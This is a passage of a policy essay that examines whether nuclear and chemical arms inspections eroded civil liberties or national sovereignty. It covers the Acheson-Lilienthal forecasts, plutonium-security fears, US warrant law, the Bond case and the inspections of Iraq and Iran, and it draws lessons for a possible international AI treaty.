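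The same freedom meant that unrelated disputes could end the inspections. Russia ended them over Ukraine, and its deputy foreign minister said in February 2026 that talks on strategic stability would require far-reaching changes in overall American policy toward Russia. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and the same dispute could disrupt an AI treaty between the two countries.

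The world had some time to adjust to New START's collapse because arsenals take time to expand. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads across its submarine fleet. If the United States and Russia used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. That would be dangerous, but each could still retaliate against the other.

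A country that left an AI treaty might keep its data centers and could immediately use them for training again. Training a leading model takes months, so three months' notice could leave other governments very little time to respond. They could ask for a longer notice period, or insist that a country's chips stay under international control after it leaves. Either demand would make the treaty more durable but take away some of the freedom that made New START acceptable to two rival powers.

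## Whether inspections gave governments more power over their citizens

New START inspectors visited military bases, so private citizens hardly noticed them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also go into private companies, and a government that promises them access needs the legal power to make those companies admit them. It may also decide to monitor the people who handle dangerous material. Since 1946, well-informed people have predicted that such powers would harm civil liberties. Most of what they feared did not happen, but some of their predictions depended on conditions that never came about.

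### The forecast of 1946

In January 1946, the US government asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) considered a system in which each country ran its own nuclear industry, promised not to build bombs and let international inspectors check. The consultants concluded unanimously that such a system offered no prospect of security.

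Barnard and colleagues thought the human difficulties were even more important than the technical ones. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments. They would also need to know where scientists, many technicians and probably students were and who employed them. Barnard and colleagues expected so many foreigners with special privileges to cause "serious social frictions", and thought Americans would find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that talented people would want a job that consisted largely of looking for bad faith.

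This forecast applied only if inspection was the sole safeguard and countries were otherwise free to run the dangerous plants. In what became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants instead recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium and operate the most dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to work out what a mine's owner intended to do with the uranium, because only the authority could legally open a mine. So the consultants proposed concentrating a great deal of power over an industry, partly to avoid intrusive policing of the people in it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is even more dismissive of outlawing all atomic energy and enforcing the ban with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth", which it says would exhaust people and still provide no security.

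Governments never created the authority. They eventually adopted something close to the system that the consultants had rejected, with national nuclear industries and IAEA inspectors. The expected social friction did not follow, probably because the inspections were much lighter than the consultants had assumed. Inspectors did not keep track of students, and if each day of fieldwork that the IAEA counted in 2023 was one inspector's day, about 39 inspectors were in the field worldwide on an average day.

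Better instruments explain part of the difference, since a camera or a seal can do work that would have taken several people in 1946. But the IAEA also accepted risks that Barnard and colleagues thought unacceptable, and Iraq exploited them. The absence of friction therefore shows that countries can live comfortably with moderate inspection, which catches some violations and misses others, but it doesn't refute the forecast.

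### The police state that plutonium was supposed to bring

In the 1970s the fear returned in a different form. A nuclear reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel and recycle as new fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to move it. Separated plutonium is much easier to carry, and about 20 pounds is enough for a bomb. The people who warned of a nuclear police state worried mainly about what governments would do to stop terrorists from stealing plutonium, and said little about foreign inspectors. Their warnings are still relevant because an AI treaty would also require governments to control something dangerous that private companies own.

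In *Policing Plutonium*, Ayres (1975) gave the most detailed legal argument. He conceded that twenty years of security measures in the private nuclear industry had posed no serious threat to civil liberties. He expected this to change if the United States approved commercial recycling, because trucks would then carry separated plutonium between plants and thousands of civilian workers would have access to it.

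Ayres predicted that the government would start with those workers. A 1974 law already purported to let the Atomic Energy Commission investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty". Kerr-McGee had required workers at its nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma to take lie-detector tests. It asked them whether they had talked to reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with a colleague. Workers who refused the test ended up in menial jobs.

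Surveillance of outsiders would come next. A report to the commission had called for infiltrating groups that might try to obtain bomb material. Ayres did not expect judges to be much of an obstacle, because they had refused none of the 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

Ayres thought an actual theft would be worse. Well-wrapped plutonium is about as hard to detect from a distance as gold or heroin, so the police would have to search a city building by building. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and a warrant must normally describe the particular place to be searched. But in 1967 the Supreme Court had allowed warrants for housing inspections across a whole area, without evidence against any particular home. Ayres thought judges would extend this reasoning to a citywide hunt for plutonium. The government might also declare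 martial law, impose curfews and hold civilians in military custody. If the thieves set a deadline of only a few hours, he expected measures that would "approach the establishment of tyranny".

He wanted the government to weigh the loss of liberty before it approved recycling, because afterward every restriction would look necessary. He did not claim that nuclear power in general would produce a police state, and he mentioned safer alternatives, such as mixing the plutonium with highly radioactive material so that thieves couldn't handle it.

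A British royal commission reached a similar conclusion the following year, although its chairman, the nuclear physicist Brian Flowers, supported nuclear power. In *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, Flowers (1976) warned that if the country came to rely on plutonium for its energy, an effective security organization might have to infiltrate dangerous groups, monitor nuclear workers and ordinary citizens, and search or clear whole areas in an emergency. He said he was worried about the next fifty years, which end in 2026, rather than the present or the next decade. His commission found it hard to believe that widespread surveillance would arise in Britain, though it thought oppressive governments might resort to it. It mainly feared that monitoring would grow slowly, or that a serious incident would occur after the country had become too dependent on plutonium to give it up.

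The writer Robert Jungk made a broader prediction in his 1977 book *Der Atomstaat* ("The Nuclear State"), which Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy* summarizes. He expected fear of terrorism and nuclear accidents to make industrial countries link their public and private data banks into one system for watching their citizens. He tied this to a rapid increase in the number of nuclear plants and waste sites, whether or not they used recycled plutonium. He also expected nuclear employers to screen their workers for any sign of an unruly temperament or an unorthodox way of life.

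### What became of the plutonium economy

The United States never tested Ayres's prediction, because it never adopted commercial plutonium recycling. In October 1976, President Ford said the country should no longer regard recycling as inevitable, and President Carter postponed it indefinitely the following April. Both were mainly trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and civil liberties were at most a minor reason.

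By 1977, forecasts of the industry's size were falling sharply. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a report published that year by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares early projections with newer ones. The early projections were for 2,000 US reactors by 2020 and a plutonium workforce of more than a million people. The newer ones were for 507 reactors in 2000 and no more than 20,000 jobs needing a security clearance. The country actually had just over 100 reactors in 2000 and no commercial plutonium industry.

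Britain built a large plant to recycle nuclear fuel at Windscale, on the coast of Cumbria, after a 100-day public inquiry. Parker (1978), a judge, reported in *The Windscale Inquiry* that he had found no evidence that guarding plutonium had so far unduly interfered with civil liberties, but he admitted that he had little evidence to go on. To protect national security, he had refused to hear how the plant was guarded or how far the authorities investigated its workers, their families and their friends.

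Parker acknowledged that officials cannot find people with violent plans without also putting innocent people under surveillance, if only to find out that they are innocent. The government had said that it would not watch opponents of nuclear power unless it thought their activities were subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful. Civil-liberties groups objected that "subversive" could mean almost anything. Parker sympathized but saw no solution except to make a minister answer to Parliament for any excess. He also recommended that an independent person or body check the security measures.

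The government preferred to reduce the problem through engineering. In May 1977 it promised to design security into nuclear plants, partly to minimize the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties, according to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament. Parker heard evidence that terrorists would find plutonium almost impossible to use if the plant shipped it as fuel rods made dangerously radioactive by a short time in a reactor. Such a measure protects the material without requiring surveillance of the workers.

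Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world, but never came to depend on it. The fast reactors meant to burn the plutonium did not get past the prototype stage. Flowers's plutonium economy did not arrive within his fifty years, so his warning was not tested. The stockpile still needed guards, and in 1976 Parliament allowed the atomic energy police to carry firearms. Their successors, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, patrol nuclear sites and the surrounding few kilometers and escort shipments. This did add to the state's power, though people who stay away from nuclear sites may never encounter it.

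France comes closest to meeting Ayres's condition. It has used recycled plutonium in some of its ordinary power reactors since 1987, and trucks carry the plutonium across the country, yet it is still a democracy. It declared a long state of emergency in November 2015 in response to an attack on Paris with guns and explosive vests. France's experience is evidence against the idea that recycling leads inevitably to a police state. It is weaker evidence of how a democracy would react if someone stole enough plutonium for a bomb, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has.

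Jungk's prediction of linked data banks now looks more accurate than his explanation for it. Governments built huge surveillance systems, but mostly because of non-nuclear terrorism and because people began to conduct their lives online. Germany expanded its surveillance powers while it was closing its nuclear plants.

The nuclear industry produced some abuses on a smaller scale. West Germany's secret service illegally bugged Klaus Traube, a manager at the company building a plutonium-fueled reactor, because it suspected him of passing secrets to terrorist sympathizers. Kerr-McGee's lie-detector tests were another case. By about 1981, US authorities were using surveillance and infiltration against a broadly defined class of nuclear "terrorists", according to the law-review article *The Setting*. So there was some truth in the warnings, even though the plutonium economy never arrived. But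 the abuses came from police, secret services and employers who would have worried about theft or sabotage with or without a treaty, and had little to do with international inspectors.

How much a government intrudes depends partly on how much risk it will accept. *The Non-State Adversary* describes three positions Americans held in 1977 on securing plutonium. Some thought it was so dangerous that it required a system with practically no risk, and that such a system would be incompatible with a free society. Others thought ordinary security measures would be effective and tolerable. A third group wanted the government to accept a slightly higher risk of theft in return for much less surveillance, and to always choose the security measure that least restricted liberty. They believed officials whose goal was zero risk would inevitably turn to intrusive vetting and preventive spying.

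That last argument should worry supporters of an AI halt if a single hidden project could defeat the halt, because they would then find it hard to accept a little more risk for the sake of liberty.

### A warrant for the inspectors

Few American lawyers seem to have doubted that the United States could join a treaty with inspections. In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), the legal scholar Louis Henkin argued that the government's power to make treaties clearly covered inspection of weapons at every stage from manufacture to use, though such a treaty would still have to respect the Bill of Rights. Henkin also pointed out that the United States could not ask other governments to accept inspections that its own constitution or politics would rule out.

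The Fourth Amendment was the main difficulty. The Supreme Court had ruled by 1978 that health, housing and workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, but it has made exceptions for some closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers, on the theory that anyone who starts such a business expects inspections. Those exceptions might cover a plant that makes nerve-agent ingredients, but probably not a paint factory. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could in principle also reach a warehouse or a private home.

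When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, it attached 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that inspectors would need a warrant whenever an owner refused to let them in. Congress made this requirement law in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

The government must first ask the owner or manager for permission, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, the government can ask a federal judge for a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of a violation. The government must show, among other things, that the convention covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, like the one police need in an ordinary investigation. The judge must find probable cause to believe that a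 search will turn up evidence of a violation, and the warrant must describe the place and what the inspectors are looking for.

Suppose another country accuses a private American company of making nerve agent, based on an intercepted phone call that it won't say how it obtained. A judge might well decide that this isn't enough for a warrant. The inspectors would then have to wait outside while the government looked for better evidence or tried to persuade the owner to let them in. The refusal would not automatically be a violation, because American negotiators had insisted on a clause on constitutional limits. But the accuser would probably not be satisfied, and five days could pass quickly. Americans therefore have real protection against unjustified searches, but it weakens verification to some extent. Nobody knows by how much, because no challenge inspection has taken place.

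Congress also tried to stop officials from using inspections for other purposes. An FBI agent accompanies the international team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency may not. Their presence could lead to fines for unrelated violations, such as a leaking drum. Companies can sue the US government if they lose trade secrets because of an inspection. Anyone who obstructs an authorized inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000. A similar law that Congress passed for the Additional Protocol in 2006 also requires the owner's consent or a warrant for most visits to private sites.

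Australia is a useful comparison because its constitution has no bill of rights. Its Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 made developing or using chemical weapons a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The act requires permits for facilities that handle the most important chemicals above certain amounts, and it created national inspectors, who also accompany OPCW teams. Inspectors generally need consent or a magistrate's warrant to enter private premises. Australia therefore provides much the same protection as the United States, but through ordinary legislation. A later parliament could remove that protection by a simple majority, while removing it in the United States would be much harder.

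### Carol Bond and the chemical weapons law

The clearest case of overreach came from the criminal part of the American law. The convention requires its members to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone under their jurisdiction. The 1998 act did so broadly, defining a chemical weapon to include any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless someone has it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose.

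Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she went to the friend's house at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. The local police did little, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She received six years in prison.

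All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of this kind. He noted that under the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct and was therefore unconstitutional in her case.

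The case shows how prosecutors can apply a law that Congress passed to carry out a treaty to matters unrelated to that treaty. They did not need bad intentions to charge Bond, because the law defined a serious crime broadly. The courts took seven years from the charges to correct the prosecutors. However, inspectors played no part in the case, and a government could pass an equally broad criminal law without an inspection treaty. The lesson for an AI treaty is mostly about drafting. If a law made it a crime to possess or run "dangerous AI" without saying how large or capable the system had to be, prosecutors could use it against people who posed no threat to the treaty.

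### Which powers grew

The main additions to government power in these cases were as follows.

| New power | Who is subject to it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding reports on materials, equipment and production | Nuclear operators, makers of listed equipment, chemical companies above set amounts | Thresholds, confidentiality rules |
| Bringing international inspectors onto private property | Mostly the same companies; in a challenge inspection, potentially anyone | Consent or a warrant, government escorts, limits on what inspectors may look for |
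| Punishing the possession or use of chemical weapons | Everyone | Criminal trial, appeal |
| Investigating nuclear workers' backgrounds | Applicants and employees in sensitive jobs | Rules on what counts against them, some right to reply |
| Armed nuclear police, in Britain | People at or near nuclear sites and along transport routes | Limits on where the officers may act |

The last two powers came from fear of theft and sabotage. Apart from the ban on chemical weapons itself, the powers that came from treaties mostly apply to companies that chose to enter a regulated business. They did not give governments a reason to watch the general population. A treaty that obliged governments to track what researchers were working on would be harder to confine to such companies.

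Whether these checks work also depends on the country. A warrant protects a company owner only if the judge can safely refuse to issue it. In a dictatorship, the implementing law still adds little to the government's power, because officials could already enter any factory they liked.

### Do inspected countries become less free?

No published study seems to have measured whether accepting intrusive arms inspections changed how free a country was, though the relevant data would not be hard to combine. Political scientists regularly score countries on democracy and civil liberties, and the IAEA publishes the date each Additional Protocol took effect.

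Simply comparing states that have an Additional Protocol with states that don't would be misleading, because democracies may have been more willing to sign. The states with a protocol would probably look freer, since they include every member of the European Union, along with Canada, Japan and Australia. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 90 autocracies, that 90% of the democracies and 60% of the autocracies accept a protocol, and that inspections have no effect on freedom. Then 144 states have a protocol, and 90 of them, or about 63%, are democracies. Of the 46 states without one, only 10, or about 22%, are democracies. Someone who looked only at these percentages might conclude that inspections nearly triple a country's chance of being democratic. This kind of selection could also hide a harmful effect.

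A better study would follow each country over time and compare it with similar countries that had not yet accepted a protocol. Even that might not detect much, because inspectors seldom use their extra powers, and elections, coups and wars change a country's score far more than a visit to a centrifuge manufacturer could. A finding of no effect would be reassuring about inspections on that scale, but not about a much larger system.

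American inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union in 1988, and the country became much freer over the next few years. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to open up the country probably explains both, so the timing doesn't show that inspections made it freer.

Individual countries offer some evidence in the meantime. Turkey and Hungary became much less democratic during the 2010s, while their protocols were in force. Their leaders weakened the courts and brought much of the news media under friendly control, but nuclear inspection laws had no known role. Venezuela also became much less democratic, without a protocol. If inspection powers were an important tool for would-be autocrats, we would expect at least one to have visibly used them by now.

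Inspections did not make dictatorships freer either. Cuba, Turkmenistan and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi all brought Additional Protocols into force and remained dictatorships. Iran went on imprisoning dissidents while it applied its protocol. Syria's government admitted chemical-weapons inspectors during a civil war and continued to kill its own people. Arms inspectors have no mandate to examine a country's prisons, and a government can show them its uranium without giving up control over anything else.

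These dictatorships are weak evidence about whether inspections cause repression, because their citizens had so little freedom left to lose. Democracies are more informative. A researcher could count how often their governments sought warrants under the implementing laws, how often judges refused them, how many people prosecutors charged, and how many of the accused, like Bond, had nothing to do with a weapons program.

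## Whether inspection gave outsiders power over the inspected states

Inspection laws added little to what most governments could already do to their own citizens. Governments may have more reason to complain than their citizens do. Several have accused inspectors of exceeding their authority, spying for hostile countries or supplying a pretext for air strikes. Iraq and Iran made the most serious accusations, and some of Iraq's turned out to be true.

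### The IAEA and the OPCW as powers in their own right

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. It spends a little over a third of that on safeguards, or less than €1 million for each state it inspects. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general from 1997 to 2009, used to compare the safeguards budget to that of the Vienna police. The OPCW is much smaller. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that it has about 100 inspectors and loses expertise because staff may stay for only seven years. This limit also makes it harder for inspectors to become a permanent group with interests of their own.

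| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | More than €400 million, including nuclear safety, medicine and other work | About €80 million |
| Mandate | Check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use; promote nuclear technology | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons and check that nobody makes new ones |
| Governing body | Board of 35 states | Council of 41 states, under a conference of all members |
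| Votes needed to find a violation | A majority of board members voting | Two-thirds of all council members |
| Strongest penalties | Ending technical help, suspending membership privileges, reporting a state to the Security Council | Suspending membership privileges, recommending joint measures, referring a case to the Security Council |

The IAEA's board can condemn a state fairly easily because it needs only a simple majority. On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3. On September 9, 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Neither resolution would have passed under the OPCW's rule, which would have required votes from two-thirds of the board, or 24 members.

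Members have accused both organizations of outgrowing their mandates. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, which had used its Security Council veto to end an earlier investigation, protested that the convention gave the OPCW no such power. The objection had some merit, because members could not have added the power by amending the convention, which a single opposing vote can block. They instead treated it as part of their existing duty to oversee compliance. Still, the staff received this power from governments rather than taking it themselves. In January 2023 the new investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped the chlorine at Douma, but they had no authority to punish anyone.

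Russia made a similar complaint about the IAEA between 2012 and 2014. It objected that the agency's staff had begun tailoring inspections to each state without clear permission, and that the method left too much room for judgment and for tips from foreign intelligence services. The staff wrote two long explanations, promised to stay within the existing agreements and kept using the method. The inspectors did widen their own discretion, but only in choosing among visits they were already entitled to make.

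Strong states have had more success in pressuring inspectorates. José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who first led the OPCW, was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention while the United States was considering an invasion. The United States accused him of mismanagement, and in April 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani believed that the United States wanted to keep his inspectors out of Iraq. An international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

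North Korea shows how little an inspectorate can do by itself. In 1992 IAEA samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, citing American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then suspended the withdrawal in return for talks with the United States. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

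After inspectors caught North Korea, it could still bargain, refuse and leave. This is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Hanson's remark about weak global regulators, that states stayed free because nobody could catch them. But the case offers little comfort to supporters of an AI treaty, because North Korea used that freedom to build nuclear weapons.

### Two analyses of who inspects whom

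Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days searching it for lessons that apply to AI. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues examined 99 provisions for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recorded whether the parties inspected each other, created a new organization to do it, or used inspectors from an existing one.

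In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In treaties with more members, they did so in 53% of the 38 mechanisms, and independent organizations did the inspecting in 47.4%. *Who Watches?*, by a second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, provides the counts behind these percentages, although it puts the number of agreements at 31. Governments have therefore handed inspection to an independent body less often than talk of an "IAEA for AI" might suggest. They have been readier to do so for checking accusations, where independent bodies conduct 9 of the 13 mechanisms.

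These numbers count the mechanisms that treaties allow, whether or not inspectors used them. A challenge inspection that nobody has ever requested counts as a mechanism, as does a type of New START visit that took place dozens of times. Many of the bilateral mechanisms come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they do not represent 61 separate decisions about whom to trust. The 13 challenge mechanisms are too few to support a firm conclusion.

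The other analysis, *Who watches the watchers*, addresses the question of power more directly. It is the study of 128 agreements that critics of the nuclear order cite, and it coded each agreement for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). It found a link between access and burden, which isn't very surprising, because a treaty that opens more places to inspectors usually requires more declarations for them to check. It also found that recourse lagged behind, which is more worrying.

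Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can take most disputes with the agency to an arbitration tribunal, but it cannot contest the board's finding that the agency is unable to verify the state's nuclear material. That finding is the one most likely to bring sanctions. New START had no tribunal, but the United States and Russia could retaliate against each other, so they needed formal recourse less than weaker states do.

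*Who watches the watchers* acknowledges that the coding records whether a mechanism exists, not which countries it falls on. On paper, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild. The sample also includes many agreements with little inspection. In a separate analysis of 128 agreements from the database, dating from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight.

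In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provided for verification. The four highest scores were 59 for the 1991 START treaty, 57 for New START, 54 for the INF Treaty and 49 for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores themselves, so small differences mean little. But three of the top four were treaties between two superpowers that inspected each other on equal terms, which is evidence against the idea that deeper inspection necessarily brings domination. Under the fourth, the Iran deal, only Iran opened its nuclear industry to the inspectors.

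### The unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, so no other country can join the original five. The other members admit inspectors, while the five need only "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline and no inspectors to check their progress. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, and the unarmed majority lost its best threat, which was to refuse to renew it.

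The five still have their arsenals, but they have not entirely ignored their side of the bargain. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made deep cuts.

The IAEA has mainly inspected states without nuclear weapons, and not all of them were weak. For decades, Japan, Germany and Canada took a large share of its inspections because they had large nuclear industries and no bombs. They resented some of the burden, but it would be hard to argue that the inspectors ruled them. They also benefited, because each could be more confident that its neighbors weren't building bombs.

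Countries that refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty often did better than its drafters intended. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear sales to non-members, in return for inspections of its civilian reactors but not its military ones. India also regularly sits on the IAEA's board, where in 2005 it voted to find Iran in breach of safeguards that India had refused to accept. Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons, never joined either, so IAEA inspectors do not check its reactor at Dimona. In 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear plants that were under IAEA inspection.

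The treaty's inequality has not usually let outsiders control the inspected states. That inequality becomes dangerous when a technical finding against a state gives more powerful states a reason to punish it.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted the most intrusive inspections in modern history, three days after the Security Council demanded them in April 1991. The Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body called UNSCOM, staffed largely by experts on loan from governments, handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, fly their own helicopters and use pictures from an American spy plane. The Council also tied the ban on Iraqi oil exports to the inspectors' findings, so their reports could greatly affect living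 conditions across the country.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. That September, after inspectors found documents describing the nuclear weapons program, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a Baghdad parking lot for four days. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents.

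Inspection under duress largely disarmed Iraq, even though it was determined to cheat. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tons of chemical agents. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program until 1995, when UNSCOM's investigation and then the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law forced it to admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. Inspectors blew up the program's main factory the next year. After the 2003 invasion, American-led searchers found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

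UNSCOM had also served as cover for espionage. It began intercepting Iraqi security communications in 1996 because it suspected that the units guarding Saddam were also hiding weapons. American agencies took over the eavesdropping in 1998. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation to learn about Saddam's security services, and that American technicians had hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment without telling its leaders. American officials replied that they had been helping the inspectors, though some acknowledged that the United States had benefited.

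The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included suspected weapons sites, but also the barracks and headquarters of the forces that kept Saddam in power. The eavesdropping would have been very useful for learning about those targets. Iraq never let UNSCOM return, and for nearly four years nobody inspected anything except some declared uranium, so the spying damaged the inspections as well as Iraq's sovereignty.

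The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors worked for the United Nations rather than their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, said that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors. Between November 2002 and March 2003, his teams made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. Inspectors had earlier helped outsiders coerce Iraq by finding violations, but they had no power to stop the United States and Britain from invading after the new inspections found almost nothing.

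Iraq also had reason to doubt that cooperating would end the sanctions, partly through its own fault. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, so it could not later prove that they were gone. And in March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If Iraq expected to be punished either way, it had little reason to be honest with inspectors.

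The inspections neither freed Iraqis nor gave Saddam new ways to oppress them. In the spring of 1991, before UNSCOM's first visit, his forces had crushed uprisings and killed tens of thousands of people. He stayed in power for another twelve years. Sanctions began in 1990 in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the weapons dispute later kept them in place. They impoverished ordinary Iraqis and made them more dependent on government rations. A famous estimate that the sanctions killed half a million children was probably far too high and relied on data the government appears to have manipulated.

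### Iran's three old sites

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in 1974, under the shah. The government that overthrew him kept the agreement but secretly broke it. The IAEA investigated Iran's covert nuclear work from 2002 to 2015, paused after the nuclear deal and began a new investigation in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). The new investigation followed a 2018 raid in which Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse.

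The agency found man-made uranium particles after visiting Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and the resulting dispute is still unresolved. In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* in June 2025, Rafael Grossi concluded that the three sites had been part of an organized, undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. He said Iran had tried to clean up the sites and had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. The agency could not tell whether the nuclear material involved was still missing.

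Iran rejected all of this in a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate and that Turquzabad held warehouses for goods such as detergent, food and tires. It also said that the buildings at Marivan were related to mining and that scrap-metal scavengers had pulled down a building there. Iran attributed the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage and called the agency's other evidence Israeli forgeries. It also pointed out that the board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past work in December 2015.

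Iran has a fair complaint that the agency used information from Israel, whose government was assassinating Iranian scientists. By Iran's account, the agency also connected Varamin to Turquzabad with a single poor satellite image. But forged documents would not explain the uranium particles, which Iran does not deny inspectors found. An enemy that could empty a warehouse in Tehran could perhaps have planted them, and Iran promised to supply evidence of this "in due course". Until it does, an old secret program is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for all three sites and for Iran's reluctance to discuss them. That explanation does not imply that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

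Iran had meanwhile been reducing inspectors' access. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors and called this a "sovereign prerogative" under its safeguards agreement. But ordinary inspections continued. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it.

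### Whether inspectors helped the bombers

Israel attacked on June 13, the day after the board's finding against Iran, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The finding probably made the attack easier to defend in public, but there is no good evidence that it caused the attack. An operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, and Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Many Iranians concluded that the finding had been a pretext. Within days of the attack, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

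Iranian politicians also accused the inspectors of spying. An adviser to the speaker of parliament said that IAEA chief Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). A member of parliament quoted by Iran International called the inspectors spies and asked how else the world could have learned about Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. An Iranian exile group had revealed Natanz in August 2002, six months before the IAEA's first visit.

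Iran's best evidence was supposed to be documents that it took from Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) describes the first batch as containing no concrete evidence that Grossi had cooperated with Israel, though Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source. The Jerusalem Post reported that a hardline Iranian newspaper had called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli agent, and that he had not directly responded. The agency, for its part, said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained and analyzed its confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

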